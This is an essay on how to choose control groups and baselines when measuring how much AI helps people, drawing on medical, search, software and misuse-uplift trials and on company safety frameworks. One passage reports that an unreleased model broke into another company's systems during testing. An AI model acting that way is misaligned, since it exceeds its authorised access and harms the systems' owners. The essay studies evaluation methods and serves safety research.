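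The trial's registration, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (2026), lists a target of about 1,500 participants. The researchers had calculated that about 125 people per group would be enough to detect a five-point change in clicks, so having fewer participants than planned matters little for the main comparison.

PPC Land reports the results from the June 2026 revision of the paper. When Google produced a summary, people who saw it clicked through to other websites 0.37 times per search, compared with 0.62 times for people whose extension hid it. The summaries therefore reduced clicks by about 40%. They also raised the share of searches with no such click from 54% to 73%. When Google produced no summary, the two groups behaved alike, which is good evidence that the summaries caused the difference.

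Hiding the summaries did not measurably change how satisfied people were with Google or how easy they found it to get information. Over 95% of both groups said they had noticed no change to their search pages or weren't sure. This makes an extension attractive for a search control group, because participants who don't notice that something is missing have less reason to feel deprived or look for a workaround.

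The experiment measured clicks and satisfaction but not whether people found correct answers, so it doesn't show whether a control group without summaries would score higher or lower on a task. Opening more pages could help people catch an error in the summary, waste their time, or lead them to unreliable sites.

Members of the AI Mode group dropped out at a substantially higher rate, and many tried to get around the redirection. Some installed other extensions that switch Google to a plain list of web results. Agarwal and Sen counted participants as having dropped out the first time they searched this way. Contamination can therefore also affect an AI arm, when participants avoid the AI.

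Those who stayed in AI Mode clicked through to other sites 0.36 times per search, compared with 0.53 across all searches in the ordinary Google group. They also rated their overall satisfaction 1.14 points lower on a five-point scale. People who disliked AI Mode were probably more likely to leave, so the true drop in satisfaction may be larger. The researchers treat the results for this group as exploratory because random assignment no longer guarantees that the people who remained were comparable.

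### Choosing which search engine to allow

Search engines now include AI, so researchers using a search control group have to decide whether to remove it. Removing it lets them measure what a chatbot adds to search without AI, but few people now search that way. If they leave it in, they compare the chatbot with search as people find it, but the control group then has AI too. A small difference between the groups could mean that LLMs add little to search, or that the search engine's AI summary already supplied most of what the chatbot offers.

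Whether to keep AI out of the search group depends on what the comparison is for. To find out how much LLMs have changed what a novice can do, researchers need a control group without LLMs. Someone deciding between a chatbot and Google needs a comparison with Google as it is, including its AI summaries.

A rule that allows AI summaries but bans chatbots is also hard to enforce, because Google's AI Mode lets participants move from a search to a chatbot conversation without leaving the site.

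A trial could include one search group with AI summaries and one without. Suppose people succeed 50% of the time with search alone, 55% with search and AI summaries, and 60% with a chatbot. The chatbot improves on search alone by 10 points, and the summaries already provide 5 of those. The extension that hid Google's summaries would work well for creating the two search groups, since participants hardly noticed it.

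The drawback is that detecting the 5-point difference between the two kinds of search would again take about 1,560 people per arm. A less demanding option is to leave the summaries in and record every results page, so that readers can at least see how much AI the control group was shown.

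## What makes a baseline realistic

Critics of a search control without AI summaries usually call it unrealistic, because hardly anyone searches that way now. Researchers often express the same complaint by saying that a study lacks ecological validity, which in work on AI assistance means how closely the study's conditions match the real situation its conclusion is about.

Egon Brunswik, the psychologist who coined the term "ecological validity", used it in a different sense. Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020) explain in *The 'Real-World Approach' and Its Problems* that he meant the correlation between a sensory cue and the thing in the world that the cue stands for. The size of a car's image on the retina, for example, would have high ecological validity because it is a fairly good guide to how far away the car is. Brunswik had a separate proposal, called representative design, for making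 experiments apply outside the laboratory. Researchers already try to draw participants from the population they want to describe. Brunswik wanted them to choose tasks and situations in the same way, after first specifying the situations they wanted their results to apply to.

Later psychologists merged the two ideas and often dropped the requirement to name the situations. The term now has several meanings. Clinicians who test memory and attention commonly use it to mean how well a patient's test results predict everyday behaviour, according to *Utilizing Technology to Enhance the Ecological Validity of Cognitive and Functional Assessments*. In educational psychology, *Mapping ecological paradigms in educational psychology* found that 14% of the studies it reviewed used "ecological" mainly to signal real-world relevance.

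Holleman and colleagues argue that calling a study realistic means nothing until someone says which situation the study should resemble. They describe a late 19th-century dispute over Edward Thorndike's research on how cats learn. Thorndike had shut cats in boxes that opened when the cat pushed a latch. A critic named Mills objected that cats can't act naturally in small enclosures. Thorndike replied that Mills had called the boxes unnatural without saying what was wrong with them.

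Calling a control group without AI "artificial" doesn't by itself identify a flaw, because the group may match the situation that the study is about. Holleman and colleagues give the example of a laboratory room that children find strange, which is a good place to study how they react to strange situations but not how they behave at home.

No experiment can copy every feature of the situation it represents. For a control group, the features that matter most are those that affect how well people would do without the AI or how much the AI would help them.

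### Five questions about the target situation

Most of these features come up in answering five questions.

- Which people is the conclusion about? Researchers often recruit substitutes. One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed had studied law students because practising lawyers' time was too expensive.
- Which tools would those people really use? The rules of a study may allow tools that they would never open, or forbid one that they use every day.
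- How skilled are they with those tools? This applies to searching as well as to using a chatbot.
- How much time do they have, and how much do they care about the result?
- May they ask another person? Many experiments forbid it without much discussion, although asking someone is an ordinary way to solve a problem.

Most of these questions are easy to answer for a closed-book exam, because its rules specify the tools, the time limit and whether candidates may talk. Candidates' motivation is harder to reproduce in an experiment. In the fraction experiments by Liu and colleagues, participants could skip a problem without penalty, while an exam candidate who does so loses marks. Exam candidates have also usually revised for weeks. Volunteers who haven't will probably do worse unaided, which could exaggerate how much a smuggled chatbot would help a real candidate.

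Patients at home can look for health information wherever they like. When YouGov, a polling company, asked Americans where they go first, 24% named a search engine, 22% a healthcare professional, 12% health websites, 12% friends or family, and 8% AI tools. No single source would represent this population, and a control group limited to Google would match the first step of about a quarter of them.

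People may also consult more than the source they turn to first. *Evolving Health Information–Seeking Behavior in the Context of Google AI Overviews* describes a survey of 2,002 adults in the United States, about a third of whom had used LLMs for health questions. Of those LLM users, 62% still typically went to a search engine first, and 14% went to the LLM first. For many patients, then, a realistic set of tools includes both a search engine and an LLM.

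### A trial with a usual-methods control

The simplest way to reproduce such a mixture is to let the control group choose. Bean, Payne and colleagues, mostly at the University of Oxford, did this in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), a trial of 1,298 adults in the UK that ran from August to October 2024.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about people who fall ill in everyday life, such as a 20-year-old student who suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, on a five-step scale from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen those answers, listed the medical conditions that could explain the symptoms. Each participant got up to two scenarios at random, chose a level of care and named the conditions behind that choice. The named conditions counted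 as correct if at least one was on the doctors' list.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to four arms and collected 600 responses from each. Participants in three of the arms had to consult a chatbot at least once per scenario. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o in one arm, Meta's Llama 3 in another, and Cohere's Command R+, which searches the web before it answers, in the third. The researchers told participants in the control arm to use whatever they would normally use at home.

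In a survey afterwards, most controls said they had used a search engine or gone straight to a website they trusted, most often the National Health Service (NHS) site. Comments from the search-engine users suggest that many of them ended up on the NHS site too. Some controls relied on what they already knew.

Bean and colleagues also gave each scenario directly to the models, 60 times per model. The table compares the models' answers with people's.

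| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using one of these models | Below 34.5% | Below 44.2% |
| People using their usual methods | Up to about 48% | No significant difference from people using a model |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people with chatbots (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). Fewer than 34.5% of the chatbot users' responses included one, so the odds ratio implies a rate of at most about 48% for the control group. The four arms identified the right level of care about equally often, 43% of the time overall, compared with 20% for random guessing.

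People who used a chatbot were worse at identifying what might be wrong than people who used their usual methods, and no better at deciding what to do. The models' own high scores were therefore a poor guide to how much a chatbot would help patients. Similarly, in the trial by Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 alone scored higher than doctors who could consult it.

The chatbots' knowledge was lost in two stages. First, a relevant condition came up in only 66% to 73% of conversations, well below the rate when the models read the whole scenario. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the user's first message left out important details, and the user mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those. Second, users picked out the correct suggestions only slightly better than they would have by choosing at random. The chatbots named 2.2 conditions per conversation on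 average, of which 34% were correct, and 39% of the conditions in users' final answers were correct.

The models' scores alone are therefore an unrealistic guide to their value for patients, because patients don't arrive with a written summary of the case. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) makes this criticism of medical AI testing more generally. Doctors get the missing information by asking questions. In an older study cited in the paper, the diagnosis that doctors reached from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final one for 66 of 80 new outpatients.

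Bean and colleagues also tried replacing the participants with GPT-4o, instructed to play a patient with no medical knowledge. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than the real participants, and their results did not predict which scenarios real people would find hard. The simulation would therefore have given a wrong estimate of how much the chatbots helped.

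### How realistic the control was

The control condition matched the target situation well on tools, since people used the sources they knew, but less well in some other ways. Participants earned £2.25 for dealing with an illness they didn't have, and Bean and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out the urgency and stress of real symptoms. A patient with a sudden headache can also feel whether it is getting worse, which isn't possible with a written scenario.

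The trial also ended at the point where many patients would turn to someone else. In a poll by KFF, a health policy research organization, 58% of American adults who had used AI for physical health advice in the past year said they later followed up with a doctor or other provider. A provider might have corrected some of the mistakes made in the trial, but others, such as wrongly deciding to stay at home, would have kept people from seeing one.

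The control group may have benefited from familiarity. Its members used their usual methods, while the chatbot users had an interface chosen by the researchers and didn't know which model was behind it. Someone who uses the same chatbot every week may have learned to describe symptoms fully. The result is good evidence about what happens when an organization tells the public to use a chatbot, but weaker evidence about people who have chosen one and know how to use it.

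It also applies to models from 2024. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to do better on medical tests but thought it unclear whether their users would benefit. Current models are much more capable. One that asks patients the right questions could prevent many of the problems in these conversations, but only another trial with real users would show whether it does.

### The drawback of letting people choose

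A usual-methods control mixes several control conditions in unknown proportions. The Oxford result could mean that the NHS website is better than a chatbot, that ordinary web searches are, or that people did best when they relied on their own knowledge. Comparing controls by the source they used wouldn't show which explanation is right, because people chose their own sources, and those who went straight to the NHS site may already have known more about health. Separating the effects would require additional arms, such as one with no assistance and one with the NHS site only.

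The mixture of sources may also include AI. Bean and colleagues told controls to use any source they normally would, but in their study diagram they labeled the control arm as online assistance "without LLM". They treated the few controls who relied on an LLM as noncompliant, even though a control who normally asked ChatGPT about symptoms was following the instruction. The inconsistency made little difference in 2024, when few controls relied on AI and Google's AI summaries were still in limited use, but it would matter in a trial today.

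In 2024, KFF found that 17% of American adults used AI chatbots for health information at least monthly. By June 2026, 29% did (KFF, 2026). Repeating the Oxford trial with the same instructions would therefore produce a different control group under the same label.

Suppose a chatbot raises the success rate by 10 percentage points for people who would not otherwise have used one, and makes no difference to people who would have used a similar one anyway. If 10% of the control group normally use a chatbot, the trial will show an effect of 9 points. If 40% do, it will show 6. The calculation is the same as for contamination, but here 6 points is the right estimate for a health service deciding whether to recommend a chatbot, because it will gain nothing from patients who already use one. The figure would be wrong only as an estimate of how much chatbots improve on web search.

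Researchers can reduce the confusion by recording what each control participant used and reporting the shares next to the result.

### Developers who refuse to work without AI

Software development in 2026 shows what happens when a study takes away a tool people normally use. After finding in early 2025 that AI slowed down experienced developers, METR began a larger experiment that August with newer tools. The 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, submitted more than 800 tasks from their own open-source projects. As before, the researchers randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI.

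METR (2026) reported in February that the results were unreliable. For the ten returning developers, tasks took 18% less time when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new recruits, tasks took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, but METR thought AI probably sped developers up by more than these estimates, because the developers and tasks that would have shown the largest gains were missing.

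Some developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. In a survey, between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One said they avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take them 20 hours by hand.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take four hours without AI. AI would save 10% of the time on five of them and 60% on the other five, so the average saving is 35%. If the developer withholds three of the tasks on which AI helps most, the average saving on the remaining seven is about 24%. Randomization can't correct this bias, because the researchers randomize only the tasks the developer submits. The 24% is a sound estimate for those seven tasks but underestimates the saving across all ten.

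Some developers were also less likely to finish an assigned task if they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they gave up on the longest tasks, the remaining ones would make working without AI look faster than it was. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

People stayed away partly because AI was useful, but METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers less willing to accept the restriction. METR also notes that a minority of developers and tasks seem to have been affected, which limits the bias. On this evidence, the true time savings were probably larger than the measured ones, but it is unclear by how much.

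METR is considering several changes, and each has a drawback. Shorter experiments with better pay could persuade more people to accept the rules. Setting fixed tasks would stop developers from choosing what to submit, but the experiment would no longer measure their ordinary work, the main attraction of the original design. Assigning each developer to work entirely with or without AI would also reduce how selectively developers choose tasks. But it would probably drive away more of the people who depend on AI, and it would need more participants to detect the same effect.

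### Whether to use a control nobody would choose

METR's difficulties support the view that researchers should stop asking people to work without AI. If few developers would accept that condition, those who do are unusual, and an employer who would never ban AI learns little from how they perform. The comparison may also overstate what people gained by adopting AI. Someone who has used it every day for a year may have changed how they organize their work and forgotten commands they once knew, so taking it away measures what they lose by giving it up.

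A trial that lets everyone keep AI doesn't solve this, because it can't measure AI's total effect. If a trial finds that a new coding assistant saves 5% more time than last year's, AI as a whole could be saving developers 10% of their time or 70%. More comparisons between AI tools can't determine which figure is right unless some study links them to work without AI. Similarly, measuring what AI adds to search and documentation requires a link to work done with only those resources.

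Some important questions are about these larger effects. METR wants to know how much AI speeds up research on AI itself, which a comparison between two assistants can't measure. A company may need to know how its staff would cope if its AI supplier had an outage, and developers who have come to depend on AI are the right people to study for that.

A control group doesn't have to match a typical working day, so a group without AI is justified when the conclusion is about work without AI. Researchers still have to find out who refused to take part and what they withheld, because a control condition that drives people away makes the estimate less reliable even when it is the right comparison in principle.

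When the decision is only whether to adopt a new tool, a staged rollout is an easier way to get a control group. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues pointed out that companies often introduce products this way. If chance or logistics determines which teams get the tool first, the teams still waiting can serve as the control group while they keep using their usual tools, including any AI. The comparison fails if managers give the tool first to the teams most likely to benefit.

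### People who stand in for attackers

Researchers who study misuse can't recruit the people they are worried about, so they use students, professionals or subject experts, whose motives and constraints differ from a real attacker's. Seven of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with practitioners in July and August 2025 concerned worst-case misuse. One expert working on a cybersecurity study worried about whether its tasks were lifelike and said that "if it's not realistic, then who cares about the uplift that's given?"

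The five questions help show which way a stand-in might mislead. Real attackers have more time and stronger motives than volunteers, and they may also have accomplices. Active Site blocked email and messaging, which protected the comparison but also cut both arms off from human help. That may suit a conclusion about someone acting alone. A group that already includes a biologist might gain less from a chatbot that supplies a biologist's knowledge, or more, because the biologist can tell good advice from bad.

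How skilled participants should be with AI is harder to decide. An expert from an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that a complete novice who had never used generative AI would probably show little uplift, but might succeed after six months of learning to use it. A trial of first-time users could therefore make a model look safer than it would be if a practised attacker used it. The experts suggested measuring participants' AI skill beforehand, spreading skilled users evenly between the arms, or giving people some introductory training.

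If only the AI arm gets training, the trial measures the combined effect of AI and training. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists this as a threat to validity. A fairer design would give the control group equally good training in searching the web. This might reduce the measured uplift, but it would make the control group more like a determined attacker, who would presumably learn to search well.

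The practitioners also described a conflict between realism and control. A study that lasts for months in an ordinary workplace or laboratory resembles real use more closely, but it gives participants more chances to share advice or use forbidden tools. A short session in a supervised room prevents much of this but leaves out how people work over time. Paskov and colleagues recommend basing policy on several studies with different designs.

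The experts noted that LLMs join a collection of tools people already use, whereas many new treatments replace a single earlier one. They wanted researchers to say which technology or way of working the AI displaces and to choose the control that fits the decision at hand. When the right comparison is unclear, they suggested consulting other scientists or the people who will use the results. This advice comes from experience, not from tests of whether it improves studies. The researchers approached 53 people, but the group that took part was small and mostly American, with only one member from an AI company.

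### Writing the comparison down

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* includes a reporting form that makes researchers specify a comparison. The form has blanks for the population, AI access, outcome and counterfactual, and it ends with the limits beyond which the claim needs more evidence. The paper also asks researchers to justify their control condition, whether it is no tool, a placeholder interface, a different tool or standard practice.

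A completed form for the Oxford trial might read as follows. Among adults in the UK judging written medical scenarios, being assigned a chatbot running GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ lowered the odds of naming a relevant condition (odds ratio about 0.57, 95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.69). The control group used whatever they would use at home, mainly search engines and the NHS website. The comparison covered one online session in autumn 2024. Applying the result to newer models, people with real symptoms or regular chatbot users would require more evidence.

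The counterfactual is the hardest part of a usual-methods control to specify. The phrase "usual methods" would be accurate, but a reader in 2026 might think it includes ChatGPT. Naming the sources people used removes the ambiguity.

According to the guidelines, a claim that leaves out the details of the comparison usually goes further than the study supports. "Chatbots are bad at medical advice" leaves out who used the chatbots and what the alternative was. A claim that a model gives attackers "no uplift" also needs to include who tried the task, for how long, and what the control group could use.

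The form describes a comparison after researchers have chosen it. To choose one, they can start from the decision that the study should inform.

| Decision | What the control group should have | What else should match |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a health service should recommend a chatbot | Whatever patients use now, including AI | Access to family and doctors |
| Whether pupils should practise with a chatbot or alone | No assistance | Practice time and a later test without AI |
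| Whether a school should provide a chatbot in place of Google | Google as pupils would find it, including any AI summaries | Training in the assigned tool |
| Whether a company should buy a new coding assistant | Its developers' current tools, including AI | The company's own staff and code |
| How much AI adds to the tools developers had before it | Search, documentation and forums without AI | Tasks fixed in advance, and pay that keeps keen AI users in the study |
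| Whether releasing a model would help attackers | The internet and any AI that attackers can already get | Time, motivation and skill with the tools |

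## Baselines fixed to a date and baselines that move

The AI already available to the public improves every few months. A control group that can use it therefore does better each year, and the baseline for each new model rises. Researchers can accept this moving baseline or compare every model with the tools of one fixed year, such as the last year before ChatGPT.

Suppose 20% of people succeed at a task using a search engine from before LLMs, and each of the next five generations of models adds 6 percentage points.

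| | Success rate | Gain over the previous row | Gain over pre-LLM search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-LLM search | 20% | | |
| First generation | 26% | 6 points | 6 points |
| Second generation | 32% | 6 points | 12 points |
| Third generation | 38% | 6 points | 18 points |
| Fourth generation | 44% | 6 points | 24 points |
| Fifth generation | 50% | 6 points | 30 points |

Comparing each model only with the one before it shows five small improvements, but the success rate with the fifth generation is 2.5 times the rate with the old search engine.

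The choice of baseline can determine whether a model ever crosses a safety threshold. Under a 10-point rule like the one Gupta and colleagues used for Amazon's model, every generation in the example from the second onward would cross the threshold if compared with pre-LLM search, but none would if compared with its predecessor.

One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called this a "boiling frog" problem, after the story of a frog that doesn't notice its water slowly heating. The baseline rises a little at a time, which hides a large rise in what people can do. Paskov and colleagues also describe the opposite danger, that an outdated baseline no longer reflects realistic conditions.

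Small improvements between generations are even harder to detect in trials of ordinary size. With 100 people per arm, a trial comparing the fifth generation with the fourth would reach statistical significance about 14% of the time. If researchers ran a trial of that size for every generation, the chance that none of the five would show a significant improvement would be roughly 45%. Detecting the 30-point difference between the fifth generation and the old search engine takes only about 36 people per arm.

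Adding up the five results doesn't help much, because their errors accumulate. The total would be 30 points, give or take 29, from trials with 1,000 people altogether. A single trial of the fifth generation against the old search engine would give 30 points, give or take 13, with 200 people.

Comparing successive models can also miss progress that comes from users' growing skill. Another expert told Paskov and colleagues that studies often conflate how well people use AI now with how well they would use the same model after a few years of practice. Suppose growing skill adds 2 points a year to the success rate of anyone with an LLM, whichever model they have, and a new generation arrives every year. Each trial would still find a 6-point gain, because both arms benefit from the extra skill. After five years the success rate would have risen by 40 points, but the five trials would account for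 only 30 of them.

### How companies word their baselines

AI companies publish safety frameworks that describe which capabilities call for stronger safeguards. Some frameworks compare a model with the tools available in a named year, and others with whatever tools are available at the time of the comparison.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes the two dated baselines in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). A model reaches the "High" level for biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help "relative to unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". For AI that speeds up AI research, OpenAI compares its researchers with their own "2024 baseline". The cybersecurity threshold has no date.

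The 2021 baseline is close to a world without LLMs, though OpenAI was already selling access to GPT-3 that year. The 2024 baseline is further from one, because AI researchers could by then use chatbots and coding assistants. A control group with a free search engine and one afternoon would also fall well short of "unlimited access", so a trial with that group would overstate what the model adds.

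OpenAI also uses the 2021 date in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The date applies to the middle of three tiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk. The lowest tier, which has no date, includes models with "minimal advantage compared to publicly available information or search engines". As search engines gain AI features, the same model could fit both tiers because it adds little to today's search engines but a great deal to the tools of 2021. OpenAI would presumably apply the higher tier, but the wording is ambiguous.

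The newer document also handles AI research differently. Its loss-of-control tiers, which cover AI self-improvement, compare a model with expert humans and don't mention what researchers could do in 2024.

More changes are likely. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*, most of which dates from 2023 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The company said it was doing so because its Astra model might have reached the critical threshold for cybersecurity and because an unreleased model had broken into another company's systems during testing. Neither reason concerns the 2021 baseline. On September 1, OpenAI was still applying the existing framework to Astra.

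Anthropic's wording in 2025 was "2023 level online resources". McCaslin and colleagues interpret this as a way to keep AI from influencing the control group. Taken literally, the phrase could include AI, because ChatGPT and GPT-4 were both online in 2023. If the first generation in the example counted as a 2023 resource, the baseline would be 26% and the total gain would fall from 30 points to 24.

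Anthropic rewrote its main safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in February 2026, and the policy had reached version 3.4 by July. It now centres on recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, and risk reports with provision for external review. The 2023 wording predates the rewrite and may not describe the company's current baseline. Anthropic's later standard for Fable 5 is capabilities that an attacker "could not find anywhere else". That includes other companies' models, so the baseline moves whenever they release a better one.

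For Amazon, Gupta and colleagues define material uplift as the gain over "other publicly available research or tools", such as internet search, open literature and community forums. Free chatbots are also publicly available tools, so the definition seems to allow the baseline to rise. But their control group had a traditional search engine, which is closer to a pre-LLM baseline.

Meta is more explicit about its baseline, which Gupta and colleagues quote as "textbooks, internet, existing AI" from a document they date to 2026. Google DeepMind's framework also measures a model's help "relative to baseline", according to their comparison, which cites a 2024 version.

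These differences make companies' reports hard to compare. If two companies released equally capable fifth-generation models, one could correctly report a gain of 30 points over a baseline of 2021 tools, and the other a gain of 6 points over a baseline that includes existing AI.

### What each baseline can decide

A moving baseline suits a decision about one model, for the same reason that studies of marginal risk let both groups use the internet. If attackers can already succeed 44% of the time with other models, withholding the fifth generation prevents a rise of only 6 points. A fixed baseline can lead to pointless restrictions. Suppose a small company wants to release a model as good as the second generation when everyone already has the fourth. Withholding it would protect nobody, because although it beats the old search engine by 12 points, it is 12 points worse than the fourth generation.

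Companies also move the baseline when they release new models. Two rivals could take turns releasing five generations of models, and each could truthfully say that its latest model added only 6 points to the success rate possible with what was already available. Together they would have raised that rate by 30 points. Each release also makes the next one look less important, so a model approved by mistake becomes part of the baseline for judging its successor.

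A company has an even weaker argument when it counts its own earlier models as part of the baseline, because it may be able to change them. METR points out that a company can tighten a model's safeguards after release if it has kept the weights private, but not if people have already downloaded them. If the company still controls its fourth-generation model, it can reduce the risk from both the fourth and the fifth, and comparing the two leaves out that option.

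The baseline should also reflect what attackers can get from existing models. If safeguards on the fourth generation hold attackers to a 35% success rate, a fifth generation without safeguards would raise that rate by 15 points, rather than 6.

A fixed baseline is more useful for tracking the total rise in risk. A government deciding how much to spend on vaccines or on screening orders for synthetic DNA has to prepare for a 50% success rate, whichever company contributed the last 6 percentage points. A school system also needs a fixed baseline to measure the total benefit of chatbots to pupils since 2021, but a school choosing between this year's chatbot and last year's needs to compare those two.

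The drawback of a fixed baseline is that every new model will eventually exceed it by a wide margin, so crossing the threshold will no longer distinguish the dangerous ones. A company can respond by keeping the old reference year and adding higher thresholds. In the example, it might require basic safeguards at 10 points above pre-LLM search and much stricter ones at 25. Only the fifth generation would need the stricter safeguards.

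Some thresholds don't require a baseline because they describe only what a model can do. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra met the critical cybersecurity threshold because, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. A rival's model with the same abilities would also meet that threshold, even though it would add little if Astra were already available. Meeting the threshold therefore doesn't show how much difference withholding either model would make.

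Companies also have incentives to choose a flattering baseline. McCaslin and colleagues note that companies have sometimes compared their models with competitors' outdated scores, which makes a new model look more impressive. In a safety test the incentive is reversed, because a recent baseline makes the new model look less dangerous. Stating the baseline before the test would prevent a company from choosing whichever one suits the result. Publishing the success rates with old tools, with the best existing AI and with the new model would let readers compare the new model with either baseline.

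### An internet that no longer exists

Critics of fixed baselines object that nobody can give a control group the internet of 2021. Removing AI summaries from present-day search reverses only one of the changes since then. People have also published new papers, videos and AI-written pages, and other pages have disappeared. An archive can preserve old pages, but participants would also need the old search engine that ranked them. McCaslin and colleagues warned in 2025 that parts of the internet already looked fairly different from how they looked in 2023, and that an appropriate baseline might not be easy to simulate.

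The error could go in either direction. New instructional videos might help today's controls do better than people did in 2021. Today's controls might also do worse, because some have lost the habit of searching without AI.

A moving baseline is a problem for measuring how much has changed since 2021, but not for measuring what LLMs add now. To measure what LLMs add, the control group should have today's internet without LLMs. If the success rate was 20% in 2021 and is 50% with LLMs today, and new videos alone have raised it to 24%, then LLMs account for 26 of the 30 points gained and the videos for the other four. A comparison with the 2021 baseline includes both gains, so it can make LLMs look responsible for progress that came from elsewhere.

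### Using stored results

Researchers can't recreate an old control group, but they may be able to reuse its results. For example, they could give the case descriptions from Levine and Mehrotra's 2019 study of medical diagnosis to people with a current chatbot, then compare their success rate with the 54.0% that people in the study achieved after searching.

The comparison would be weaker than a randomized one because participants would not have been randomly assigned to the 2019 and 2026 groups. The new participants might know more about health or take the task more seriously. The chatbot's training data might also have included the published descriptions, which would make it perform better on them than on a new case. The stored result is most useful if the new effect is much larger than these differences could plausibly produce.

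Active Site's laboratory trial provides a more recent reference point. METR argues that the trial's internet-only results would make a later finding of, say, 15 points of uplift easier to interpret. But the control group used the 2025 internet with LLMs blocked, so its results can't show how people would perform with the tools of 2021.

The stored result is also imprecise. The controls' 6.6% success rate on the three core tasks has a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 14%. If 22% of people succeeded with a newer model in a later trial, the apparent gain would be about 15 points, but it could be anywhere from 8 to 19 points given the uncertainty about the old control group alone.

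Even a large set of stored control data can become misleading. Suppose that 20% of controls succeeded in 2025, but that 28% would succeed without AI in 2028 because new recruits have more laboratory experience. If 40% succeed with a new model, comparing them with the stored controls gives a gain of 20 points, when the true gain is 12. Researchers could run a small new control group as a check, but with 50 people its result would be uncertain by about 12 points either way, which is too imprecise to tell 28% from 20%.

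### Repeating the trial

Running new trials regularly avoids much of this problem, because each trial has its own control group. METR proposes large randomized trials about every six months, each covering several models. Between trials, companies would use quicker tests for individual releases. If regulators needed constant evidence, researchers could run a "continuous" trial, recruiting new participants as new models came out. They would still need to recruit a control group at the same time as each new model's users. Otherwise, they couldn't separate the model's effect from other changes since the previous release.

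According to METR, most of the cost of such a trial is fixed, and adding another model is straightforward once the participants are in place. That makes it practical to include both baselines. One group could use the internet without LLMs, another the best existing model, and a third the new model. Researchers would still need enough participants to measure a small difference between the two models.

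Keeping one old model in every round would help explain changes over time. If people with the first-generation model succeeded 26% of the time in one round and 30% in the next, the improvement might reflect growing skill with AI, a different group of recruits or chance, but it could not have come from the model.

Using an old model as a baseline works only if the model stays the same. One expert told Paskov and colleagues about a publicly available model that began refusing more requests after an update, when the researchers could no longer access the earlier version. The experts suggested that companies guarantee fixed versions for the length of a study. For repeated trials, companies would have to preserve those versions for years.

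The participants can't stay the same either. If researchers brought the same people back six months later, they would be more familiar with LLMs, as another expert noted, and they might remember the task. New recruits wouldn't remember the task, but they would still come from a population with more AI experience. The group without LLMs may also become less typical every year, as METR's trouble recruiting software developers suggests.

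Repeated trials also leave gaps between results. METR argues that a few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely and the company can still strengthen its safeguards. It does not extend that argument to irreversible releases, for which a trial six months later would come too late.
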